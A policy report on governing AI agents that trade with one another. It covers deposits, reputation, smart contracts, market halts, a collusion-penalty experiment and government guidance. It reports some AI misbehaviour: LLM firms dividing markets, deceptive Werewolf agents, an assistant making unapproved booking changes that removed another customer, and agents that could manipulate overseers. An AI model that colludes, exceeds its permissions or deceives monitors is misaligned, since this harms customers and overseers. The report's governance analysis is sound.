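Suppose a manager lets the purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on valves, and the agent negotiates with the supplier for three days. On the second day, the manager realises that she meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so on the third day it orders $15,400 worth of valves. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case involving server hardware. The manufacturer can prevent a repeat by making the agent check its limit before each commitment. But the supplier already has a signed order, and nobody told it about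 the lower limit.

Reid and colleagues propose that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either commits. Software at the manufacturer could then have stopped this order by comparing "400 valves, $15,400" with the current limit. The agent itself would be a poor choice for this check because it still has the old limit.

The next safeguard is a cancellation period. If the agreement gives the buyer four hours to cancel any order above $10,000, the manager may see the total in time, and the supplier loses only four hours. But a buyer can abuse this right. The purchasing agent could order the same valves from five suppliers, wait for one of them to offer a discount, and cancel the other four orders. With a cancellation fee of 1%, or $154 per order, this would cost the manufacturer $616, enough to deter it unless the expected discount is larger. The delay is harder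 to avoid, and a factory with a stopped production line may prefer to give up the right to cancel.

Now suppose the manager notices the order after six hours, when the supplier has already spent $3,000 on machining. The manufacturer's log shows that she lowered the limit on the second day. The supplier's log shows a signed order from an agent that had presented authority to spend $20,000. Both records are accurate, and each firm can argue that its agent or staff acted properly. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that the agreement name the arbitrators, set standards of evidence and specify how to resolve such conflicts. For example, it could make a lower limit binding on the other firm only once that firm receives notice of it. The arbitrator then only has to establish whether a notice arrived, which the platform's log can show.

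Under that rule the manufacturer bears the loss, which seems fair because it could have prevented the order and the supplier couldn't. The agreement still has to set the amount. If the manufacturer must take all the valves, it pays $15,400, perhaps for parts it doesn't need. If it pays only the supplier's costs, it owes $3,000, but the supplier loses its profit on the sale. If the manufacturer had sent the lower limit to the platform and the platform had failed to pass it on, the platform should pay instead. But the platform's terms may cap its liability at, say, one month's fees, so both firms should read that clause before they join.

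Arbitration and cancellation both depend on people, who work far more slowly than agents. An agent that repeats a mistake 300 times in an afternoon creates 300 disputes, and a cap on total spending would help more than a skilled arbitrator. Arbitration also requires two identifiable firms, each with enough money to pay an award.

### Trading with strangers

In the open setting, the manufacturer has no agreement with the other side. Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate there that lead to very different agents.

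One approach is to restrict the agent to a narrow task. For example, a manufacturer could let its purchasing agent collect quotes from any website but give it no means of paying, ordering or revealing the manufacturer's highest price. A hostile sales agent could still waste its time or give it false quotes, but a person would check the best quote before buying. This approach doesn't require other organisations to cooperate. It suits simple, high-volume work, such as answering customers' questions from a product catalogue, but it gives up most of what a general-purpose agent could do.

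The other approach is to let a capable agent deal with strangers and rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure to establish trust. The agent has to find other agents that follow the same standards, connect to services such as identity registries, and verify that its counterpart follows those standards. Reid and colleagues call this "polycentric governance" because several independent authorities share the work and none is in charge.

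Much of that infrastructure doesn't exist yet. Web encryption became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues found no comparable issuer for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the money to create one. Ruan checked the ecosystem around OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, against a list of 64 governance functions and found evidence for at most 19% of them. The list comes from one sociological theory, so the percentage depends heavily on whether that theory suits software agents.

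Payment networks are further along. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and some customers of two banks can use it to authorise an agent to buy for them. The merchant, its bank and the buyer's bank can see that an agent made the purchase. The buyer and the merchant may be strangers, but both have accepted the network's rules, so the arrangement is closer to the federated setting than to an open market.

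An agent that can't rely on infrastructure has to judge its counterpart by behaviour, and experiments suggest that language models do this badly. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The deceiving agents won 70% of games, whereas among competent human players the two sides win about equally often. In another study, one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points. Neither test involved trade, where an agent could also check prices and company records.

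For large purchases, the narrow agent is usually the better choice for now. Suppose an unfamiliar supplier offers the 400 valves for $13,860, which is 10% below the usual price, but wants payment in advance. The manufacturer saves $1,540 if the supplier is honest and loses $13,860 if it isn't, so the offer is worth taking only if the chance of fraud is below 10%. A purchasing agent can learn very little in a conversation that would justify that much confidence. Reputation, deposits and enforceable commitments can make such an offer safer.

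### Reputation

A reputation service collects reports after each transaction. When the manufacturer receives its valves, it reports that the supplier delivered, and the service adds this to the supplier's record. The next buyer's agent looks up the record and decides how much to risk. A careful service accepts a report only if it can match it to an actual payment, because a supplier could otherwise submit good reports from fake customers.

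A supplier that plans to cheat once, on a large order, can build a perfect record first. Limiting each order to twice the largest one the supplier has completed gives the buyer less protection than it seems to. A supplier that starts with an order of $500 can complete five orders honestly, the last for $8,000, then take $16,000 for the sixth and disappear. Reputation deters this only if the supplier's future business is worth more than the fraud. If honest trade would earn the supplier $300 a month, it would need almost four years to make $13,860.

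An agent can escape even that deterrent by taking a new identity, unless a registry ties each agent to a verified company. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers, but this also shuts out honest new firms.

Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight when they pass on and summarise opinions about other agents. The researchers recommend rewarding negative reports and auditing the reputation service, and say that no reputation system in use is both protected against fake identities and corrected for this bias. A good score can also attract more customers, who produce more reports, so the best-known supplier may stay ahead of a better one that few buyers have tried.

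### Deposits

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that an agent pay a bond into escrow before it may accept a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Otherwise the agent's owner gets it back.

A deposit stops a one-off fraud only if it is large enough. If the supplier can gain $13,860 and the overseer catches 80% of frauds, the deposit has to be at least $13,860 ÷ 0.8, or $17,325. With a deposit of $2,000, the supplier would gain $11,860 even if it were caught every time.

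Deposits work better than reputation against a supplier that returns under a new name, because the supplier must pay a new deposit for each identity. The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. Otherwise, the supplier can treat it as a fee and keep paying it to cheat again.

The burden falls on honest suppliers too. If a supplier's cost of capital is 8% a year, a deposit of $17,325 for 30 days costs it about $114, which is tolerable on an order of this size. But a small supplier with ten open orders would have $173,250 tied up, and may not have that much.

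Deposits also give buyers a reason to lie. A dishonest manufacturer could claim that the boxes arrived empty and keep both the valves and the supplier's $17,325. The outcome then depends on whoever judges the claim, and a larger deposit gives either side more to gain by deceiving that judge.

### Enforceable commitments

With an enforceable commitment, the money moves only when an agreed condition is met. One way to build this is a smart contract, a program that holds the money and that neither party can change alone. For the valve order, it could work as follows:

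1. The two agents agree on 400 valves for $13,860, with delivery to the factory by 20 November.
2. The manufacturer pays $13,860 into the contract, and the supplier can see that the money is there.
3. The supplier ships the valves.
4. The carrier's system sends the contract a signed confirmation of delivery.
5. The contract pays the supplier. If no confirmation arrives by the deadline, it returns the money to the manufacturer.

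The supplier can no longer take the money and send nothing, so it matters much less whether it has a track record or has changed its name. It can still send 400 boxes of scrap metal, because the carrier confirms only that boxes arrived. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that ordinary smart contracts can't judge the quality of complex work, and suggest that an AI judge examine the result and pass or fail it. They say the judge would need protection from manipulation and should come from an independent body. For valves, an inspection firm that opens a few boxes would probably be more dependable than an AI judge.

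A smart contract also carries out mistakes automatically. If the carrier's system goes down on 20 November, the contract returns the money even though the valves are at the factory, and the supplier has to recover them or sue. The firms can add a delay and a right to call in an arbitrator, but then they again rely on a person's judgement and on knowing who the other party is.

Related techniques can prove a fact without revealing the details behind it. For example, Reid and colleagues describe an agent that proves it has sufficient funds without disclosing the account balance. The supplier could then negotiate knowing that the manufacturer can pay, but not how much more the manufacturer could be charged.

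None of the three mechanisms protects information well. If the manufacturer shares a confidential valve design and the supplier sells it to a competitor, returning the payment doesn't make the design secret again, and the manufacturer may never discover the sale.

### A market with its own safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues combine these mechanisms to design a whole market. Their main concern is that many specialised agents could together acquire general intelligence that none of them has alone, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". They argue that the rules of the market where agents meet may be easier to control than each agent's reasoning. Most of their measures would also apply to agents that do routine tasks, such as buying valves.

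In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues describe a market for AI agents as a sandbox with controlled openings to the outside world. They call the degree of openness "permeability" and treat it as the main variable that designers can control. A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless. A purchasing agent, for example, is useful only if its orders lead to real deliveries, but every channel that carries orders out could also carry something harmful. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people verify an agent's outputs before those outputs affect real systems, but acknowledge that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them.

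To enter, an agent needs a permanent cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner, and so does any agent it creates. It must also meet minimum standards, such as resistance to hostile input and a reliable way for authorised overseers to stop it. It registers a role, which determines the data and tools it can access. For example, an agent registered to book freight transport would have no access to the market's price records.

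Once inside, agents would pay small charges that discourage harmful behaviour. At one cent per message, a negotiation of 200 messages would cost the manufacturer $2, while an attacker who sent ten million messages to probe for weaknesses would pay $100,000. Agents would also pay for filling a shared database with repetitive text, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. The designers admit that setting this charge would require a way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem, since repetition is sometimes useful.

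Automatic halts are meant for moments when many agents act at once. If one valve supplier cuts its price slightly, 500 purchasing agents might switch to it within a minute. The supplier then runs short and raises its price, and all 500 switch to the next supplier, which does the same. Reid and colleagues describe this cycle for insurance and energy, and point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, partly because of automated trading. They propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its order. Tomašev and colleagues would first raise charges or limit the rate of messages for the fastest agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. Trading would resume fully once overseers had understood the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

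Several independent human bodies would have the authority to investigate and intervene, using automated tools to keep up with the volume of transactions. Insurers would charge higher premiums for riskier agents and could refuse to cover agents without adequate controls, which would keep those agents out of the market. Certificates would help careful deployers charge more for safer agents. Without certificates, the extra cost of safety checks could drive the safest agents out of the market first.

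Tomašev and colleagues expect these layers to work well together if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. Their failures may be related, however, if language models act as traders, judges and monitors. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a false claim that deceives the purchasing agent could also deceive the judge and the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues present a proposal without experiments and say that many of the measures still need development.

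### An experiment with penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one part of such a system, penalties for collusion, in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. In an earlier version by Lin and colleagues, the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity, so 80 units would sell at 60 each. The firms in that version could not message each other, but they soon divided the market, each concentrating on the product it could make more cheaply.

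The 2026 experiment compared three conditions:

- In the "ungoverned" condition, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- In the "constitutional" condition, each agent's prompt also contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion and market division.
- In the "institutional" condition, software looked for signs of collusion in the published quantities, prices and market shares. It could warn a firm, fine it and finally suspend it, following a public list of permitted steps that also included ways back to good standing.

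The institutional software never changed the quantities that an agent chose. Each round, it showed the agent its current status, the possible penalties and how to recover.

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, for six pairings in total, with 90 runs per condition. To measure collusion, the researchers calculated how much each firm specialised in one product and how much one firm dominated each product, then compared both with the levels expected from independent competition. Dominance is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. If one firm produces 80 units and the other 5, it is about 0.89. The researchers sorted the results into five tiers, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

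The average tier was 3.1 in the ungoverned condition and 1.8 in the institutional one. Severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to 5 (5.6%). The written prohibition alone produced no reliable improvement. This is evidence against relying on a sentence in a prompt, at least for these models, which are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best. The penalties reduced market division but did not end it, since an average of 1.8 is still close to tier 2, "moderate" collusion.

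Some of the improvement may be specific to the measure, because the penalties responded to signs of market division and the tiers measured the same thing. An agent could have lowered its tier by dividing production more evenly while keeping total output low and prices high, which would have hurt customers just as much. The institutional agents also received a personal notice every round, while the constitutional agents had only a fixed text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of frequent reminders.

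Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain that penalties make collusion unprofitable when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance that collusion leads to penalties, *S* is the expected loss from those penalties, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose two suppliers each gain $1,000 a week by keeping valve prices high, and a week of collusion has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty. The expected loss from a penalty must then be at least $20,000 for each supplier. If a supplier can escape with only the loss of a $2,000 deposit by starting again under another name, the chance of a penalty would have to be at least 50%.

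The researchers knew what form collusion would take in the simulation because Lin and colleagues had described it. The software saw every quantity and price, the firms could not leave or change their names, and every fine took effect. The valve market has none of these features. Suppliers keep their quantities secret, can divide customers by region instead of by product, and may raise prices together for innocent reasons. They can contest fines in court. The experiment can't show how often an authority would punish innocent firms in such conditions, or whether sellers would stay in a market that monitored them so closely.

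### Law as part of the infrastructure

Penalties between independent firms ultimately depend on law. If a supplier ignores a platform's fine, the platform can only remove it unless a court enforces the debt. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency to examine how far existing ideas about people who act for others apply to AI agents. An agent may know more than its principal (the person it acts for), have to use its discretion, or be disloyal. Principals traditionally respond by designing incentives, monitoring the agent and enforcing penalties. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work as well for AI agents, because people can't interpret their decisions and they act at great speed and scale.

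The agents in the Cournot experiment did respond to fines, which seems to contradict his view of incentives, but they had been told to maximise profit, and a fine reduced their profit. A purchasing agent told to get the valves by Friday has no such reason to avoid a fine on the manufacturer. The fine can still work indirectly, by giving the manufacturer a reason to change the agent's instructions or restrict its permissions.

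Agency law could also settle the disputed order. A deal can bind a company even if its employee had no permission to make it, provided the company led the other side to believe that the employee had authority. A court that applied the same idea to the purchasing agent would probably hold the manufacturer to the order, even without a clause in the agreement. Firms can't count on this, though. Reid and colleagues leave open how far existing doctrines extend to AI agents, and point out that some harms arise from many reasonable actions, with no decisive contributor to sue.

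Kolt concludes that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure, built around visibility, liability and "inclusivity", by which he means regard for people other than the user. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues more broadly in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that debates about AI concentrate on what the rules should be and neglect the institutions that produce and apply them. Her examples include registration of agents and "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators that compete to oversee companies. Registration would let the manufacturer find out, before its agent paid a stranger, whom it could sue.

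Such infrastructure costs money on every transaction, including harmless ones. Deposits, inspections and arbitration make sense for valves worth $15,400 but could cost more than the goods in a $40 order. A platform can set a threshold below which few checks apply, as long as it adds together orders that were split to stay under the threshold.

Fixed costs weigh most on small firms. If certification costs $20,000 a year, a supplier with sales of $100 million spends 0.02% of them on it, while one with sales of $500,000 spends 4%. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure duties to vary with a firm's size. But a large operator could easily exploit an exemption for small firms by dividing its agents among many small companies. The platform could instead base the duties on the value at risk in a transaction, which would spare a small firm's small orders but not its large ones.

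Concentrated control is harder to avoid. An operator that admits agents, holds their deposits, judges disputes and can halt trading could ruin a supplier. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could capture this central infrastructure and use it against others. Regulatory markets divide the power among several licensed regulators, but a company that can choose its regulator may pick the most lenient. The government would therefore have to withdraw licences from regulators that are too lenient.

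Another remedy is to divide the powers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separate bodies for writing a task's rules, carrying it out and judging the result. Agents would forfeit deposits for misconduct. The system would run on a digital token, $NETX, and Ruan works for the foundation behind the project. Deposits held in the token would deter misconduct less whenever its price fell. But the separation of powers doesn't depend on the token, and a valve marketplace could adopt it with ordinary money. The marketplace's operator could pause a suspicious sales agent for an hour, while only an independent arbitrator could expel the supplier or take its deposit. The operator would still need legal protection for honest mistakes, because a supplier can lose a large order during an hour's pause. Reid and colleagues found it unclear what protection an operator would have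 if it halted a whole market.

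## How guidance becomes a standard or a legal duty

A court deciding whether the manufacturer ran its purchasing agent carefully needs some measure of care. Governments have published plenty of advice that might serve, and much of it recommends least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its present task needs. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, least privilege is among the ten incident practices that US agencies published in October 2026. It is also among the identity tenets that Booth published with three co-authors that month. But nobody can judge whether a company has followed the recommendation until someone defines what a task "needs".

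### Giving least privilege force

A recommendation gains force in stages. Someone turns it into a precise requirement, devises a test for it and decides what evidence the test should produce. An assessor then checks that evidence, and a firm that fails faces a consequence.

For the purchasing agent, a precise requirement might be: "The manufacturer keeps a list of the operations the agent needs for each task. The agent's credentials permit no other operation and expire within 15 minutes of the end of the task." Anyone with access to the ordering system can check whether the manufacturer complies.

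Suppose the system offers 60 operations and the list for ordering parts allows seven of them. A tester uses the agent's credentials to try the other 53, such as changing a supplier's bank account, and the system should refuse them all. The test doesn't involve the language model, so the result won't vary between runs.

A manufacturer that puts all 60 operations on its list would also pass, because the tester would have nothing left to try. A further test could look for permissions the agent hasn't used in 90 days and require the manufacturer to justify or remove each one. This will sometimes flag a permission the agent needs, such as one for returning faulty goods, which may happen only twice a year.

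The evidence would include a dated copy of the permissions, the system's record of the 53 refusals, and the reasons for keeping any unused permissions. A written policy of least privilege is much weaker evidence, because the company could have the same policy and still run a system that refuses nothing.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or an organisation meets a requirement. The manufacturer can assess itself, which is cheap, but it has a reason to be lenient. A customer can do it, though the manufacturer may not want customers inside its ordering system. An independent auditor avoids both problems but is usually paid by the firm it audits, so in many industries an accreditation body checks the auditors.

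A firm that fails to comply might lose a contract, pay a higher insurance premium, be fined or have a weaker position in court. Without any such consequence, firms that comply bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid.

US federal agencies already go through these stages for ordinary software. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, contains a control on least privilege that covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users". A companion volume lists the documents assessors should examine, the people they should interview and the mechanisms they should test. Federal law requires agencies to apply the catalogue's controls, and many of their cloud suppliers have to meet them too. The wording of the least-privilege control fits an AI agent, but it is hard to list in advance what access a program needs when it chooses its own steps, and the catalogue contains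 little to help assessors with that.

### The guidance from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026) lists six agencies, because both CISA and the NSA took part for the United States. In the document itself, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies sort the risks into five classes:

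- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when somebody steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include a system that checks an agent's permissions once at start-up and relies on that answer from then on.
- Behaviour risks include an agent that reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as by disabling security updates to keep a server running.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which errors and attacks can spread.
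- Accountability risks arise when a result follows from a chain of decisions and nobody can tell which component caused it.

One of the agencies' invented scenarios closely resembles the purchasing example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust what it sends them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The attacker would have gained much less if the agent's permissions had been narrower.

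The agencies' firmest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also want organisations to consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. A manufacturer that took this literally might let its agent compare public prices but not place a $15,400 order. However, the agencies don't define "low-risk", and much of their advice concerns riskier work. For example, they recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones. They may mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, since their conclusion advises deploying agents in steps, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". An assessor would have to know which reading applies.

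The agencies treat connected agents mainly as parts of one organisation's system. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of trusted agents and refusing any agent that isn't on it. They also want organisations to separate agents with different functions and to keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents. The manufacturer can take these steps for its own agents and could add the supplier's sales agent to its register. But a unified log would require the supplier to hand over its records, and the agencies don't explain how separate firms should arrange that.

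Some of this advice would need correcting before it could become a requirement. The agencies recommend mutual TLS for calls between agents "to ensure non-repudiation", which means a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS authenticates the connection but doesn't sign each order, so the agents would also have to sign the orders to give the manufacturer evidence it could later show to an arbitrator. The agencies also suggest that redundant agents check each other's outputs, but they don't warn that language models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

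The six government agencies that issued the guidance acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature. Their disclaimer says that the guidance is general information, not legal advice, and that the governments accept no liability for losses from relying on it. The guidance could still acquire legal weight indirectly, because a court in a negligence case may consult published advice to decide what a careful company would have done. A manufacturer that gave its agent unrestricted access to its bank account would then have to explain why it did not follow the guidance.

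The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) has already applied the guidance to a real case, which it presents as an example of an agent finding a loophole that its user had not explicitly approved. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Least privilege would have helped most in the gym's own system, where one customer's access should not extend to another customer's place in the queue. A rule that applies only to whoever deploys the agent would not cover that system.

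### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, more than three months before the joint guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework and the joint guidance both came before the US incident practices of October, although the National Law Review calls those practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents.

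Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps. An organisation should assess the risks and limit its agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give users the information and training to act responsibly. Least privilege belongs in the first step. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which developed the framework, announced an update on 20 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

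The six agencies ask organisations to consider whether to use an agent at all. Singapore's framework is more useful to a company that has already decided to use one, because it covers managing the agent as well as securing it. But none of the four steps deals specifically with agents from different firms, so the manufacturer would have to work out how "limits on agents' powers" apply to a freight agent it doesn't control.

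Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is for every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, and that these organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A freight firm whose agent books the wrong lorry therefore probably can't escape a claim just by showing that it followed the framework, though the evidence might help it show that it took reasonable care.

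### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST is better placed to turn advice into tests, since writing technical standards and ways to measure against them is its main work. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, sets out a programme with three parts:

- NIST will help industry develop standards for agents and promote US leadership in international standards bodies.
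- It will support open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains.
- It will advance research on the security and identity of agents.

According to NIST (2026), the research covers authentication and identity for interactions between people and agents and among agents. NIST also develops security evaluations, partly so that consumers can compare products. Such an evaluation could become the test that current guidance lacks. But the initiative also aims to widen adoption of agents and maintain US dominance in the technology.

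The initiative began by collecting opinions. NIST's centre for AI standards, then called CAISI, issued a request for information on agent security with a deadline of 9 March, and comments on the separate identity paper were due by 2 April. The centre also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what holds back the use of AI in particular sectors. A request for information doesn't oblige anyone to act, but it lets NIST learn what companies already do, which helps it avoid writing requirements they can't meet.

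The most concrete plan is a series of "overlays" for AI, which NIST proposed in August 2025, before the initiative began. An overlay is a selection of controls from the 800-53 catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. For least privilege, for example, an overlay could require an agent's permissions to expire when its task ends, and an assessor could check this with the methods agencies already use.

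NIST proposed five overlays, two of them for agents. Digital Health Insights describes the single-agent overlay as covering tools like coding assistants that act within a company's environment, and the multi-agent overlay as covering several agents that coordinate on a complex workflow. That description fits a manufacturer that runs all its agents itself. It is less clear whether the multi-agent overlay would help the manufacturer deal with a supplier's agent negotiating for a higher price.

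Both sets of controls for AI agents were still proposals when NIST last updated its project page on 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* links to an outline of only one of the five sets. That outline, published in January, covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications.

Meta Intelligence reports that NIST also plans to release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026, with A2A and MCP as its baseline. Firms could use such a profile to learn which parts of the two protocols their agents need to support. There was no sign of its release by the end of October. The plan itself is doubtful because NIST's launch announcement doesn't mention a profile, and Meta Intelligence's list of the initiative's three parts (interoperability, security, and testing and evaluation) doesn't match NIST's own. The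 manufacturer shouldn't delay a purchase to wait for it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers every stage from setting requirements to imposing consequences for breaking them. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and sells or uses it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. If the manufacturer buys its purchasing agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the manufacturer is the deployer. If the manufacturer builds the agent itself, it is both provider and deployer.

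The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as machinery, and systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring staff or assessing people's creditworthiness. Buying valves is not a listed use, but allocating work to people based on their behaviour or personal traits is, so the freight agent would probably be high-risk if it gave jobs to drivers according to their record of punctuality.

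The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. It must also complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market, which it carries out itself for most of the listed uses. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

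The Act requires protection against attackers who exploit a system's weaknesses, but leaves the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a European standard recognised for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Least privilege could therefore gain legal force in Europe if such a standard required it.

Those standards were late, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The freight firm has until December 2027 to prepare, and authorities can't fine it for missing the duties before then.

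### Why interacting agents fit the Act poorly

Suppose the sales agent again understates the weight of the valves, and the freight agent sends a driver with a small van. The driver can't load the pallet, so the freight agent records a failed job and gives him less work the following week. The high-risk rules are meant to prevent this kind of harm, but they don't apply to the sales agent that made the error or the purchasing agent that passed it on.

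The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. After a sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems. But both duties fall on the freight agent's provider, which can't inspect the sales agent and may not know it exists. The provider could still make the freight agent compare the stated weight with the number and type of parts, which would have caught this error.

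An assessment before sale is also a poor way to find problems that depend on which other agents an agent later interacts with. The Act requires a new assessment when somebody substantially modifies a high-risk system. A new trading partner probably doesn't count as a modification, because the system itself hasn't changed, even though its inputs now come from a different agent.

Another duty in the Act applies more widely but has a similar gap. Providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system are told it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty protects people, so a sales agent need not identify itself as an AI to a purchasing agent. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Those duties apply to individual models, and the Act makes nobody responsible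 for the arrangement that the three firms' agents form together.

One remedy would be to give some duties to whoever connects the agents. A marketplace operator, for example, could be required to test typical combinations of agents and investigate failures that involve more than one company. This would work in the federated setting, where there is an operator, but not when the purchasing agent finds a supplier on the open web.

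### Audits required by law and audits promised

In the United States, Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, while the federal government has a voluntary agreement with companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

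The accord and the Illinois law both rely on auditors, but they differ mainly in what happens to a company that skips the audit or ignores its findings. A state can take a company to court for breaking its law, but only if the company is within its jurisdiction. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the displeasure of the White House. It might also face a complaint under US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, if it publicly promises an audit and secretly avoids it. One advantage of the accord is that a single text covers six of the most important companies.

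Neither kind of audit helps much unless somebody specifies what the auditor must check. Otherwise, an audit could mean either confirming that a developer has a policy on least privilege or using an agent's credentials to try forbidden operations. Even a thorough audit of a model's developer would reveal little about the permissions that the manufacturer's own staff have given the purchasing agent.

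The official documents differ as follows:

| Document | Addressee | Interaction between agents | Test | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Organisations that build, sell or run agents | Identity, separation and logs, mainly within one organisation | Many kinds recommended, no pass mark | None directly |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents in Singapore | No separate step | Left to the organisation | Voluntary; existing law still applies |
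| NIST's identity tenets | Organisations that manage agents' identities | Identity and delegation | Demonstrations planned | Voluntary |
| NIST's planned overlays | Users and developers of AI systems | One of the five proposed sets | Could use the catalogue's existing methods | None yet |
| Ten incident practices | Mainly organisations that train or evaluate agents | Incidents that involve one or more agents | Drills and audits, no pass mark | Voluntary |
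| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Resilience and monitoring duties for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, often by the provider | Fines; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Focus on each company's own controls | External audit | Voluntary |

### What developers disclose

Without a legal duty, companies choose what to publish about their agents' safety, and most publish little. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could plan and act through tools with limited supervision, were available to the public, handled general tasks and needed no programming to set up. Each agent also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. The sample contains 12 chat products, such as ChatGPT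 Agent and Claude Code, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. A second person reviewed every entry, and each company had four weeks to correct its own entries. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. The share was highest for the business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and only three agents had documented third-party testing.

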